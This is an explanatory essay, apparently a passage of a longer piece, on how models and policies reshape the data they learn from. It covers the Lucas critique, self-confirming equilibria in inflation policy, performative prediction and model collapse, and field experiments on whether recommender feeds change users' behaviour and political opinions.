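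Schorfheide estimated a similar DSGE model separately for three periods. The estimated share of firms unable to reconsider their prices was 78% in 1955–69, 57% in the inflationary years 1970–79, and 79% in 1987–2004. This supports Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, and it doesn't depend on letting one parameter drift while holding the others fixed. But Schorfheide's estimates of how an unexpected interest rate cut would affect inflation relative to output largely overlapped across the three periods. Economists who had studied only the 1970s or only the 1990s would have disagreed about how firms set prices, but would have given a central bank much the same advice about this trade-off. This may be an example of Marschak's point that a policy question may need only some combination of parameters to stay the same. However, the estimates are imprecise, so the overlap could be hiding a real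 change.

Even B, the willingness to work, changed when taxes did. Schorfheide calculated it for each quarter from 1949 to 2003, using American data on hours, wages, consumption and taxes. After a 1% rise in the tax rate on labour, B rose by about 1%. The model probably overstates how much taxes discourage work, and the rise in B offsets that error, though higher taxes may have made Americans keener to work. In either case, an economist who held B fixed when predicting the effect of a tax rise would have got the wrong answer.

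Macroeconomists have continued to argue about this. Sergi lists papers from 2010 to 2014 in which economists, including some at institutions that use DSGE models, conclude that these models are vulnerable to the Lucas critique after all.

### Measuring responses instead of modelling them

If the details of structural models are the problem, relying on fewer of those details would help. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that under certain conditions economists can calculate the effects of a new rule from measured responses to past policy shocks. A policy shock is a surprise departure from the rule in force, such as an interest-rate rise that the central bank's usual behaviour doesn't explain.

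Sims and Tao Zha proposed an earlier method in 1995 that used a single kind of shock. The economist takes the measured effect of a surprise change in the interest rate and assumes a new surprise in every period, each just large enough to make the new rule hold. Lucas's objection applies to this method because the people in the calculation are surprised every time, whereas people who knew the new rule would anticipate the changes and act early. McKay and Wolf address this by adding shocks that consist of news about future policy.

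A two-year example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose a rise in costs would add 4 points to inflation this year and 2 points next year if the central bank left its interest rate alone, as it always has. Economists have managed to measure the effects of two kinds of departure from this habit:

- a surprise one-point rise in the rate this year lowers inflation by half a point this year and does nothing next year
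- news this year of a one-point rise next year lowers inflation by half a point in both years

The bank is considering a new rule, under which it would raise the rate by two points for every point of extra inflation. Call the surprise rise this year a and the rise announced for next year b. Then

- extra inflation this year = 4 − 0.5a − 0.5b
- extra inflation next year = 2 − 0.5b

The new rule requires a to be twice this year's extra inflation and b to be twice next year's. The second equation then gives b = 2 and extra inflation of 1 point next year. Putting b into the first equation gives a = 3 and extra inflation of 1.5 points this year. Making these predictions required no knowledge of patience or of how often firms change their prices.

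If it used only surprises, the calculation for this year would leave out b. The surprise rise would have to be 4 points, and extra inflation would be 2 points instead of 1.5. The half-point difference is the effect of people knowing this year what the bank will do next year.

The substitution works because people in McKay and Wolf's setting care only about the interest rates they expect. A borrower who expects the rate to be two points higher behaves the same way whether the cause is a rule or a one-off decision. The main condition is that policy affects private behaviour only through the current and expected future path of the policy instrument. Many DSGE models satisfy this condition, including some in which households differ greatly. A model that Lucas published in 1972 does not, because people in it use what they observe to infer things they can't see directly, and a change of rule alters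 what their observations mean.

The method also requires the economy to be approximately linear, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect, and a given shock has the same effect in a boom as in a slump. For this reason McKay and Wolf don't recommend it for changes in the inflation target. It suits questions about how strongly a central bank should react to temporary disturbances. It would not have helped the government in Lucas's inflation example, which wanted to raise inflation permanently from 2% to 6%.

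The last requirement is a lot of evidence. The two-year example needed two kinds of shock, but an exact answer for a real economy needs the measured effects of news about policy at every future date. Economists don't have nearly that much, so McKay and Wolf combine the shocks they do have to come as close to the new rule as possible, without using any later surprises. They tried this with two well-known series of American interest-rate shocks, one short-lived and one more gradual, to estimate how the economy would have responded to a setback in investment technology under various rules. The two series were enough to imitate several rules closely, including one that targets total spending, but not a rule that holds the interest rate constant, because rates still fell too far under even the best combination.

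If a researcher supplies an objective, such as keeping both inflation and output steady, the same measurements are enough to find the best rule for achieving it, but they contain no information about which objective to choose.

McKay and Wolf's method drops much of the detail of a structural model, but it still assumes that private behaviour follows the same equations under the old and new rules. If firms reconsider their prices more often when inflation is high, responses measured in decades of low inflation won't hold in a period of high inflation. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez quote the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote in 1962 that "the concept of structure is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". On this view, an economist who calls a parameter structural is making an empirical claim about a range of policies, and should specify that range. The share of firms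 that reconsider their prices each quarter may well be the same under any two interest-rate rules that keep inflation near 2%, but the estimates from the 1970s give good reason to doubt that it would be the same at 6%.

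## What happens when a model is refitted to data it has shaped?

Governments and companies usually refit their models as new data arrive. A central bank adds each quarter's figures to its estimates, and Netflix resumes training its homepage system every day. Regular refitting can be a simple response to the Lucas critique, because a model that has become inaccurate after a policy change will soon receive data from the new policy. It works less well when the model also determines the policy, and therefore which data arrive.

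### A government that keeps refitting the wrong curve

Thomas Sargent studied this problem in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), a book that Sargent and Söderström (2000) summarise in an article of the same title. A government re-estimates a Phillips curve every period and uses it to choose the inflation rate, but ignores the effect of people's expectations on the curve. In a simplified version, suppose that in truth

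- unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

The government wants both unemployment and inflation to be zero, so it minimises unemployment² + inflation². Inflation misses its target by a small random amount each period, which gives the government variation to fit a line to. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume it uses only its latest records, from a period when expectations were constant.

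People at first expect no inflation, so unemployment in the records follows the line 5 minus inflation. The government treats this line as fixed and chooses inflation of 2.5%, expecting unemployment to fall to 2.5%. Once people expect 2.5% inflation, average unemployment returns to 5% and the new records lie on a different line, 7.5 minus inflation. The government refits its model and chooses inflation of 3.75%, then about 4.4% after the next refit, and the gap between inflation and 5% halves each time.

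The process stops at 5% inflation. People expect 5%, unemployment in the records equals 10 minus inflation, and a government that believes this relationship will choose 5% again. Its loss, inflation squared plus unemployment squared, is 5² + 5² = 50. If people knew that the government would keep inflation at zero, unemployment would still be 5% and the loss would be only 25. But the government thinks zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment. This would be true only if the cut in inflation took people by surprise, and the government's records contain no lasting cut that would correct its mistake.

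Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium: people act on beliefs that the resulting data never contradict. The beliefs can still be wrong about policies that nobody has tried. Sargent (2008) points out that wrong models can survive and keep influencing policy because they match the historical data. Sargent and Söderström call the government's position an "experimentation trap". The government would discover the role of expectations if they varied enough, but they stay the same because its policy doesn't change.

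In Sargent's full model, the government sometimes escapes high inflation by luck. It wrongly suspects that the economy is changing, so it gives recent data more weight. A run of shocks can then make inflation look less useful for reducing unemployment, and the government lowers inflation a little. The public comes to expect lower inflation, and average unemployment stays about the same. The recent data now include several inflation rates with similar unemployment, so the government estimates an even weaker trade-off and lowers inflation again. In a simulation of 1,000 periods, inflation starts near 5%, drops almost to zero and stays low for a long time. Eventually the government rediscovers the short-lived trade-off, and inflation slowly rises again. A government that weighted all its data equally would end up stuck at the high rate.

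Sargent used this to explain why American inflation rose in the 1970s and fell under Volcker. The evidence is mixed. Given actual American data, the model recommends lower inflation in the late 1970s, as his explanation requires, but even the better of its two versions misses actual inflation by a wide margin from 1973 to 1990. Sargent, Williams and Zha later put more of the blame on the shocks of the 1970s, which led policymakers to misjudge the trade-off. In a rival account, *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, the self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation, and high inflation arises when policymakers underestimate both the persistence of inflation and the normal rate of unemployment. Sargent and Söderström hoped their own explanation was wrong, since it implies that high inflation will return. *Escaping Nash and volatile inflation*, a Bank of England paper, argues that this forecast is probably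 unfounded because the model leaves out how much central banks have changed.

High inflation returned after the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve waited more than a year before raising interest rates. Sargent and Noah Williams proposed an explanation in 2025, and QuantEcon's online lecture *The Lost Conquest* reproduces a simplified version of it. For decades the Federal Reserve had responded strongly to inflation, so bursts of inflation faded quickly. A model fitted to those decades makes inflation look naturally short-lived, and a central bank that relies on it will see little need to respond strongly. The Kansas City Fed concluded that policymakers may need to treat the persistence of inflation as a result of their own policy.

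In the lecture's simulation, an artificial central bank that learns in this way barely changes its recommended interest rate in 2021. With the beliefs it held in 2000, it would have recommended more than 4% before the real central bank had changed its rate at all. From 1991 to 2025 its recommendations have a correlation of 0.95 with actual rates, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and the model penalises large changes. The simulation also holds the bank's beliefs fixed during 2020 and 2021, so it could not have learned from the first year of the surge. Sargent and Williams acknowledge that the loose policy may instead have had fiscal causes.

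### When people anticipate the advice

The government in Sargent's account had the wrong model of the economy. *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2019) shows that even a correct structural model can produce biased estimates if people expect the government to act on them.

Suppose a government wants to know how costly bankruptcy is before it sets the tax on profits. Firms can deduct interest payments from their taxable profits, so a high tax encourages borrowing, while a high cost of bankruptcy discourages it. With invented numbers,

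- borrowing = expected tax rate − cost of bankruptcy
- new tax rate = 35 − 0.5 × (estimated cost of bankruptcy − 10)

The tax rate today is 35 and the true cost of bankruptcy is 20, so the right new rate is 30. An economist who assumes that firms expect the tax to stay at 35 will estimate the cost as 35 minus borrowing. But the firms can work out that the government will cut the tax to 25, so they borrow 25 minus 20, or 5. The economist then estimates the cost as 35 minus 5, or 30, and the government sets the tax at 25, as the firms expected. The economist's estimate would have been correct only if the true cost had been 10, because the government would then have kept the tax at 35.

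In this example, anticipation pushes the estimate too far from 10. With other responses, it can pull the estimate too close to the value that justifies current policy, or make the estimate fall when the true value rises. Chemla and Hennessy calibrate another example to the 2017 US corporate tax cut. In it, firms that foresee the cut borrow less, and an economist who overlooks their foresight overstates the cost of bankruptcy eightfold.

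The proposed remedy is to let the firms in the model expect the advice that the economist will give. Suppose real firms expect the correct tax of 30 and so borrow 10. The economist first assumes that they expect a tax of 35, which gives an estimated bankruptcy cost of 25 and a recommended tax of 27.5. Assuming that they expect 27.5 gives a cost of 17.5 and a tax of 31.25, and the next round gives a cost of 21.25. The estimates converge to a cost of 20 and a tax of 30, where the advice matches what firms expected. For this to work, borrowing must either always rise or always fall as the cost of bankruptcy rises, after accounting for firms' anticipation of the advice. Otherwise two different costs could lead to the same borrowing, and the economist could not tell which was true.

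The method also assumes that firms can foresee an economist's conclusions, which is a strong assumption. But people can anticipate simpler systems. In an earlier draft, Chemla and Hennessy apply the argument to companies that estimate consumers' tastes to set prices or design products. Similarly, a viewer may avoid clicking on a silly video to keep similar ones out of the feed. If the recommender treats the missing click as a dislike, its estimate is wrong for the same reason as the economist's.

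### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Machine-learning researchers call the study of these loops performative prediction. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast need not invalidate itself. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the forecast sways some voters. We can plot the eventual share against the forecast share, both from 0 to 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the two shares are equal, so a forecast at that point comes true even after publication.

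In the original *Performative Prediction* paper, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), a group that included Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, extended this idea to models that make separate predictions about many people. They write θ for the numbers inside the model, unlike Lucas, whose θ described people's behaviour. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. The standard theory of supervised learning covers the special case in which D is the same for every θ. When it isn't, there are two ways for a model to be the best:

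- θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ)
- θ is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower loss on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ)

A test of stability compares all models on the data that the deployed model produced, while a test of optimality evaluates each model on the data it would produce if it were deployed.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. We can think of the coin as a person who either clicks on a football video or doesn't. A feature x is +1 for football fans and −1 for everyone else, and

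- chance of a click = 0.5 + (μ + εθ)x
- forecast = 0.5 + θx

μ (mu) describes how much fans differ from other people to begin with, and ε (epsilon) how strongly forecasts affect behaviour, perhaps because the platform shows a video more prominently to people it expects to click. The loss is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.25.

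A platform that starts with θ = 0 forecasts 50% for everyone. Fans click 70% of the time and others 30%, so the platform refits the model to θ = 0.2. The new forecasts raise the fans' rate to 75%, so the next refit gives θ = 0.25, and the one after gives 0.2625. The series settles at the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267, where fans click 76.7% of the time, exactly as the model forecasts. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

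| Model | θ | Forecast for fans | Fans who click | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Stable model | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal model | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |
| Optimal model after one refit | 0.3 | 80% | 77.5% | 0.175 |

The optimal model's forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points, yet it has the lowest loss. If p is the true chance of a click, the expected loss is

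- p(1 − p) + (forecast − p)²

The stable model's expected squared error is 0.767 × 0.233 = 0.179, with nothing added for error in the forecast. The optimal model's is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1² = 0.170. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between fans and others, which adds the 0.1² term, but the exaggeration also makes people more predictable, which reduces the error by more.

Ordinary retraining would replace the optimal model. On the data the optimal model produces, a forecast of 80% for fans would have a loss of only 0.160, so the refit looks like an improvement. Once the platform deploys the refitted model, people become less predictable and the loss rises to 0.175. Further rounds of retraining lead back to the stable model.

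If people react against forecasts, as drivers do when they switch to a road reported as clear, ε is negative. With ε at −0.25, the stable model has θ = 0.16 and the optimal model has θ of about 0.133, so the optimal model understates the difference instead of exaggerating it.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining converged quickly in the football example because people responded only mildly to the forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general result that uses three quantities:

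- ε, the sensitivity of the data: changing the model by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance
- γ (gamma), the minimum curvature of the loss: a large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best fit
- β (beta), the smoothness of the loss: moving a data point changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much

They measure how far the data moves with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. In the football example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor equals ε, which is 0.25, and the distance shrinks by three quarters each round.

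Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the chance of a jam, and the road jams whenever the forecast is below one half and stays clear otherwise. Retraining then alternates endlessly between forecasts of 1 and 0, because the chance of a jam drops from 1 to 0 at a forecast of one half, so no forecast matches the chance it produces. The forecast with the lowest loss is one half, even though the road always stays clear when the service issues it.

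The theorem also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. The viewer who gradually gets bored breaks this assumption, because the same videos bring in less watch time after a week than on the first day. Later researchers have extended the result to some cases where the data take time to adjust.

Retraining can also damage a model even when nobody's behaviour changes. Language models that learn from text written by earlier models may lose parts of the original distribution, which is called model collapse. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of human text. A random sample of 1,000 words misses it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the word won't write it, so a successor trained only on that model's output can't learn it either. Developers can keep the human text in the training data so that the word remains available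 to every later model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe collapse as a hypothetical scenario and cite a proof by Quentin Bertrand and others that retraining converges if the share of machine-made data is small enough.

### How stability differs from a self-confirming equilibrium

A stable model resembles Sargent's self-confirming equilibrium. Refitting it to the data it produced gives the same model back, even if a better one exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

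Sargent's government, however, uses its fitted curve to pursue an aim other than prediction, so the curve can match the data perfectly while the government bears a cost of 50 instead of 25. In performative prediction, the only objective is to predict well. Sargent's model also explains that the data respond to policy because people form expectations about inflation. But performative prediction, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out, assumes that people's data respond smoothly to the model, without describing what those people want.

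Perdomo and colleagues show that if people respond weakly enough to a model and each round brings enough new data, retraining stays close to the stable model once it gets there. A platform with millions of users would probably stay closer than a central bank with a couple of hundred quarters of data, so chance would be less likely to move it out of a bad equilibrium.

A company can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to the records it already has and seeing whether it changes. To find the optimal model, the company needs to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed, which is the problem Lucas identified. If people respond weakly, the company has less need to find the optimal model, because under certain conditions the stable and optimal models are close together. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that a stable model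 can be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which a company can directly minimise the loss after deployment. Companies can also assume a particular form for people's responses. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, this can require much less data than trying out many models, but if the assumed form is wrong, more data won't remove the error.

D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, may itself change when policy changes. In Chemla and Hennessy's model economy, firms respond to the tax they expect next, so the same current tax can produce different data. Users who learn how a platform uses their clicks could change D(θ) in the same way.

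Multicalibration, a property that auditors can test, requires forecasts to be right on average within many overlapping groups of people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model whose forecasts pass such a test on the data it produces is approximately stable under squared error. In the football example, the stable model would pass and the optimal one would fail by ten percentage points. An auditor using this test would detect the optimal model's exaggeration, but not that the stable model had raised the fans' click rate from 70% to 77%.

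### Learning about people and steering them

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering by splitting the loss of a newly deployed model into two parts:

- loss after deployment = loss on the current data + change in loss due to the model's effect on the data

Learning lowers the first part and steering lowers the second. Suppose the platform replaces the stable football model with the optimal one. On the current data, the loss would rise from 0.179 to 0.197, because the optimal model predicts a 90% click rate for fans who click 76.7% of the time. The model's effect on fans would then lower the loss by 0.027, to 0.170. A company would never make this change if it judged new models only on existing records, but it would if it deployed both models and kept the one with the lower loss.

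A very low error rate can be a warning sign when a model is refitted to data it has shaped. If everyone pays the house prices a model predicts, for example, the model will look perfect however little it captures about houses. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, study systems like this, which learn partly from their own predictions. They prove conditions under which a model's errors shrink towards zero and others under which they keep growing, and they find both patterns in experiments on synthetic data.

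*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that the choice of loss also affects which outcomes a system encourages. Schools across Wisconsin use an early warning system that predicts which pupils will drop out. The system succeeds when the pupils it flags stay in school, which makes its predictions wrong. Squared error penalizes those wrong predictions, and would give a better score to a system that made flagged pupils more likely to drop out.

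*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for equilibria altogether and recommends that institutions engage continuously instead. The paper is right that an equilibrium can be a bad outcome, as Sargent's 5% inflation was. But the institutions would still have to work out what effect a different model would have had.

How far a company can steer people depends on its performative power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define this as the largest average change in people's data that the company could cause by taking any one action from a given set. Under certain conditions, this power limits how much the company can gain by steering. A company with no performative power can only learn about people as they are, much as a small farm has to accept the market price of wheat. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that companies with high performative power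 can steer whole populations towards more profitable behaviour. In a simple economic model, performative power is greatest for a monopoly and increases when the company can personalise its predictions. It falls to zero if two companies offer perfectly substitutable services, though few real platforms are so easy to replace.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate Google's power over a price-comparison site by combining an experiment with some assumptions. The experiment found that consistently moving the top search result down could divert as much as 66% of its clicks. They assume the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result and cautiously use this lower figure, about 53%, for both. If 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its traffic. Google could have this large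 effect on where people click without changing what they want.

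## Do recommender systems change their users, and by how much?

Moving a search result diverts clicks on the same day. Google has also measured a slower effect, in which people change how they use its search page because of what it has shown them before. Other researchers have since run experiments on whether recommenders change how people signal their tastes, whom they follow and what they think.

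### Users who learn what to expect

Companies usually try out a new design with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the old version and others to the new one. A short A/B test of advertisements can give the wrong answer because it may end before users change how they respond to them. In an invented example, a search page shows two advertisements and people click on each in 3% of searches, for a total of 6 clicks per 100 searches. The company tries four advertisements, people click on each in 2.5% of searches, and the total rises to 10. But if the extra advertisements are poor, people may learn to skip all of them. If the click rate for each advertisement falls to 1.4%, the page gets 5.6 clicks per 100 searches, fewer than it got with two advertisements.

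Google's researchers call this learned neglect "ads blindness". Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they separated it from the immediate effect of a change. Two groups see different versions of the page, usually for about three months, and then both get the same version. Any remaining difference in their clicking must come from what they saw earlier. To track the learning as it happens, the researchers also show the new version each day to a fresh random sample of people who have nearly always had the old one, and compare them with people who have had the new version all along. Both groups see the same page that day, so they differ only in what they saw before.

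In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. They found that people's willingness to click drifted towards a new level after each change, in a direction that depended on the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked. A single learning speed fitted all ten changes reasonably well. The effect on smartphones was strong enough that Google cut the number of smartphone advertisements by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and O'Brien say was good for both the business and users.

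Few field experiments come closer to Lucas's household, which changed its spending when its income followed a new pattern. The click rate in a short A/B test is a reduced-form number that reflects habits people learned under the old advertising policy and revise after some experience of the new one. Google's researchers also built a model that predicts the eventual change in clicking from early measurements. It worked for many changes to which advertisements appear, but changes to the design of the page were much harder to model. In Hurwicz's sense, the model is structural for one range of changes and not for another. The researchers also had very few examples to fit it to, because each one took months to produce.

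People who use Google's search page can react to useless advertisements without knowing how Google picks them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people also respond to what they believe about the algorithm. They analysed how 657 people used a custom music player in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing. Those told that likes and dislikes would count more gave an average of 11.7 of them, against 6.4 for those told that listening time would count more.

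In fact, the player chose every song at random. The groups differed only in what they believed, so the difference in clicking can't have come from better songs or changed tastes. Participants may have tried to please the researchers, but that doesn't explain why the group told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than the group told nothing, since neither group's instructions mentioned likes. This suggests that people already assume likes count, and click less when they think something else counts instead.

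Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the system faster.

Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on their own platforms. Some ignored songs they liked, for fear of getting too many like them, and others used a private browsing window or kept separate accounts for different moods. This would mislead a recommender that treats a missing click as a dislike. Ten minutes on an unfamiliar player isn't enough to measure how common such behaviour is on Spotify, and people may misreport their own habits. But the experiment suggests that if beliefs about the algorithm are enough to change behaviour,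 a popular article about how a feed works could change the data the feed receives, even if the company hasn't changed the code.

### Changed opinions

People who choose songs to steer a music player's recommendations keep the same taste in music. It is harder to test whether a feed changes people's political opinions, because they choose much of what they see and may already have been looking for it.

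To deal with this problem, Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). In three of their four experiments, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from sets of four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos on the same side as the last one watched and two on the other side, while a slanted system offered three on the same side and one on the other.

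Two other studies changed people's real feeds with a browser extension. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, then moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 American election. Some favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added articles from reliable news outlets.

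X let its users choose between its algorithm and a chronological list of posts from the accounts they followed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues didn't have to alter the feed for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned people to one of the two and paid them to stay on it.

| Experiment | People | Exposure | Opinions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | about 23 minutes | mostly no detectable effect of the algorithm; largest significant shift 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | slanted system changed which videos people chose |
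| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | warmth towards the other party, out of 100: up 2.1 with fewer hostile posts, down 2.5 with more | no significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | up to 6 months | gap in warmth between own and other party down 1.5 out of 100 | minutes per day: X up 0.32, Facebook down 0.37, Reddit down 0.20 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account |
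| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | no significant change | no significant change |

These effects are small. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Stray and colleagues' combined measure of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move the same person by about one percentile. They tested ten outcomes and found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. But they note that the gap in warmth between the parties has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so a 1.5-point drop would undo more than two years of growth.

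On the copy of YouTube, most of the change was in what people watched. The slanted system lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised it by 6 points for liberals. People choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. With the slanted system, their first choice has a 75% chance of being on the same side as the opening video. Their second has a 62.5% chance (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because anyone who picks the one opposing video is then offered three more like it. The average over four choices is about 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced system. The slanted system therefore seems to have changed what people watched by changing what was available, without strengthening their preference for their own side.

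The experiments were large enough to detect average opinion shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. In some conditions, people with moderate views shifted measurably depending on whether the researchers first showed them a conservative or a liberal video, so the survey could detect persuasion when it happened. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage had no more effect than a sequence that stayed equally extreme throughout.

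These results count against the popular story that YouTube's recommendations quickly turn ordinary viewers into extremists. But they come from showing people one extra like-minded video in every four recommendations, for less than half an hour, on two issues Americans had already heard a great deal about. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect from months or years of viewing, or a strong effect on a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations also weren't tailored to each person's viewing history, whereas YouTube's can be.

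A longer trial doesn't always find a larger effect. Piccardi and colleagues found that feelings warmed by 2.1 points after one week. At that rate, the warming would reach about 40 points after twenty weeks, but Stray and colleagues ran their rankings for months and found a change of 1.5 points in a similar measure. The comparison is rough, because they tested different rankings and could only alter what people saw on desktop computers, but it suggests that the effect levels off, as the click rates on Google's advertisements did. Stray and colleagues also suspect that they measured the effect after it had settled, citing evidence that users take about three months to respond to a change in a platform.

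The timing and the choice of participants may also have helped Piccardi and colleagues find an effect. They ran their experiment in the summer before a presidential election and admitted only people whose feeds contained a certain amount of politics. For these reasons, an outside researcher commenting for the Science Media Centre on the version published in *Science* in 2025 warned against generalising about the size of the effect.

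### After the algorithm is switched off

People in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment answered short surveys inside their feeds. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. In the survey after the experiment, the differences in emotion were no longer significant. The change in warmth towards the other party remained, but the researchers measured it only a day after the experiment ended. Stray and colleagues took their last survey while the new rankings were still running, so their results can't show what happens when people return to the normal feed.

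Gauthier and colleagues provide the best evidence on persistence, though it is indirect. Before their experiment, 24% of participants used the chronological feed and 76% used the algorithm. Chronological users who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several issues. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Algorithm users who switched to the chronological feed for seven weeks didn't move to the left, which suggests that the algorithm's effect doesn't wear off quickly.

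This asymmetry may arise because people who switch the algorithm off still see posts from accounts they followed while using it. X's algorithm shows people posts from accounts they don't yet follow, and it showed posts by political activists more often than the chronological feed did. Among former chronological users, 11.7% of those who spent seven weeks on the algorithm followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, against 8.0% of those who didn't. This also changed the chronological feed, which shows only followed accounts. For people who had tried the algorithm, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of about 60%.

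This is auto-induced distributional shift on a real platform, because the algorithm changed users' follow lists, which help determine what they see and respond to later. The effect can last even if people's minds are easily changed back, since a follow list stays the same until somebody edits it. YouTube's recommendations may depend less on the distant past. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Homa Hosseinmardi and others in which automated accounts with a history of extremist viewing switched to moderate videos, and the recommendations quickly stopped reflecting that history.

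The asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from those who hadn't, in ways that make them react more strongly to the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The experiment didn't observe anyone switching the algorithm on and then off again, which would have been a more direct test. The data on whom participants followed also came from a fairly small sample, which included 556 former chronological users.

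During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on their political attitudes. If the explanation based on follow lists is right, this earlier result is weaker evidence than many people thought that the algorithms had little political influence. The experiment measured the effect of removing an algorithm from people who had already used it, perhaps for years, and removing X's algorithm had no measurable effect either.

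Trials like these also don't measure what happens when a whole platform changes, because a few thousand people with a different feed won't affect what everyone else posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta experiments, arguing that ranking algorithms may shape attitudes indirectly by rewarding some kinds of post and so changing what people write. The same paper reports that users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed.

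Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce hostility further if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would have a reason to change what they post. That seems plausible, but an experiment on individual users can't confirm it. Economists met the same difficulty when they generalized from one household to a whole economy.

### What simulations can add

Before most of these experiments, researchers studied feedback loops mainly with mathematical models and simulations. In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated recommenders that learn from people who already follow recommendations. In the simulation, this loop made users behave more alike and benefit less from the system. Chaney and Stewart later worked on the YouTube experiments with Liu and colleagues, who cite the simulation as an example of the unexpected consequences such loops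 can have.

Behaviour can become distorted in this way even when people's tastes are fixed. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) gives a model in which ratings go wrong under that condition. Suppose that one hotel deserves 7 points and another deserves 6. Each has a special feature, such as its location, that one visitor in four values at 2 extra points, and liking one hotel's feature is independent of liking the other's. A booking site begins by showing the correct scores. Visitors then choose the better hotel unless they value only the worse one's feature. All the guests of the worse hotel therefore value its feature and rate it 8. Most guests of the better hotel don't value its feature and came only because of its higher score, so its average rating is about 7.6. Based on these ratings, the site would rank the worse hotel first.

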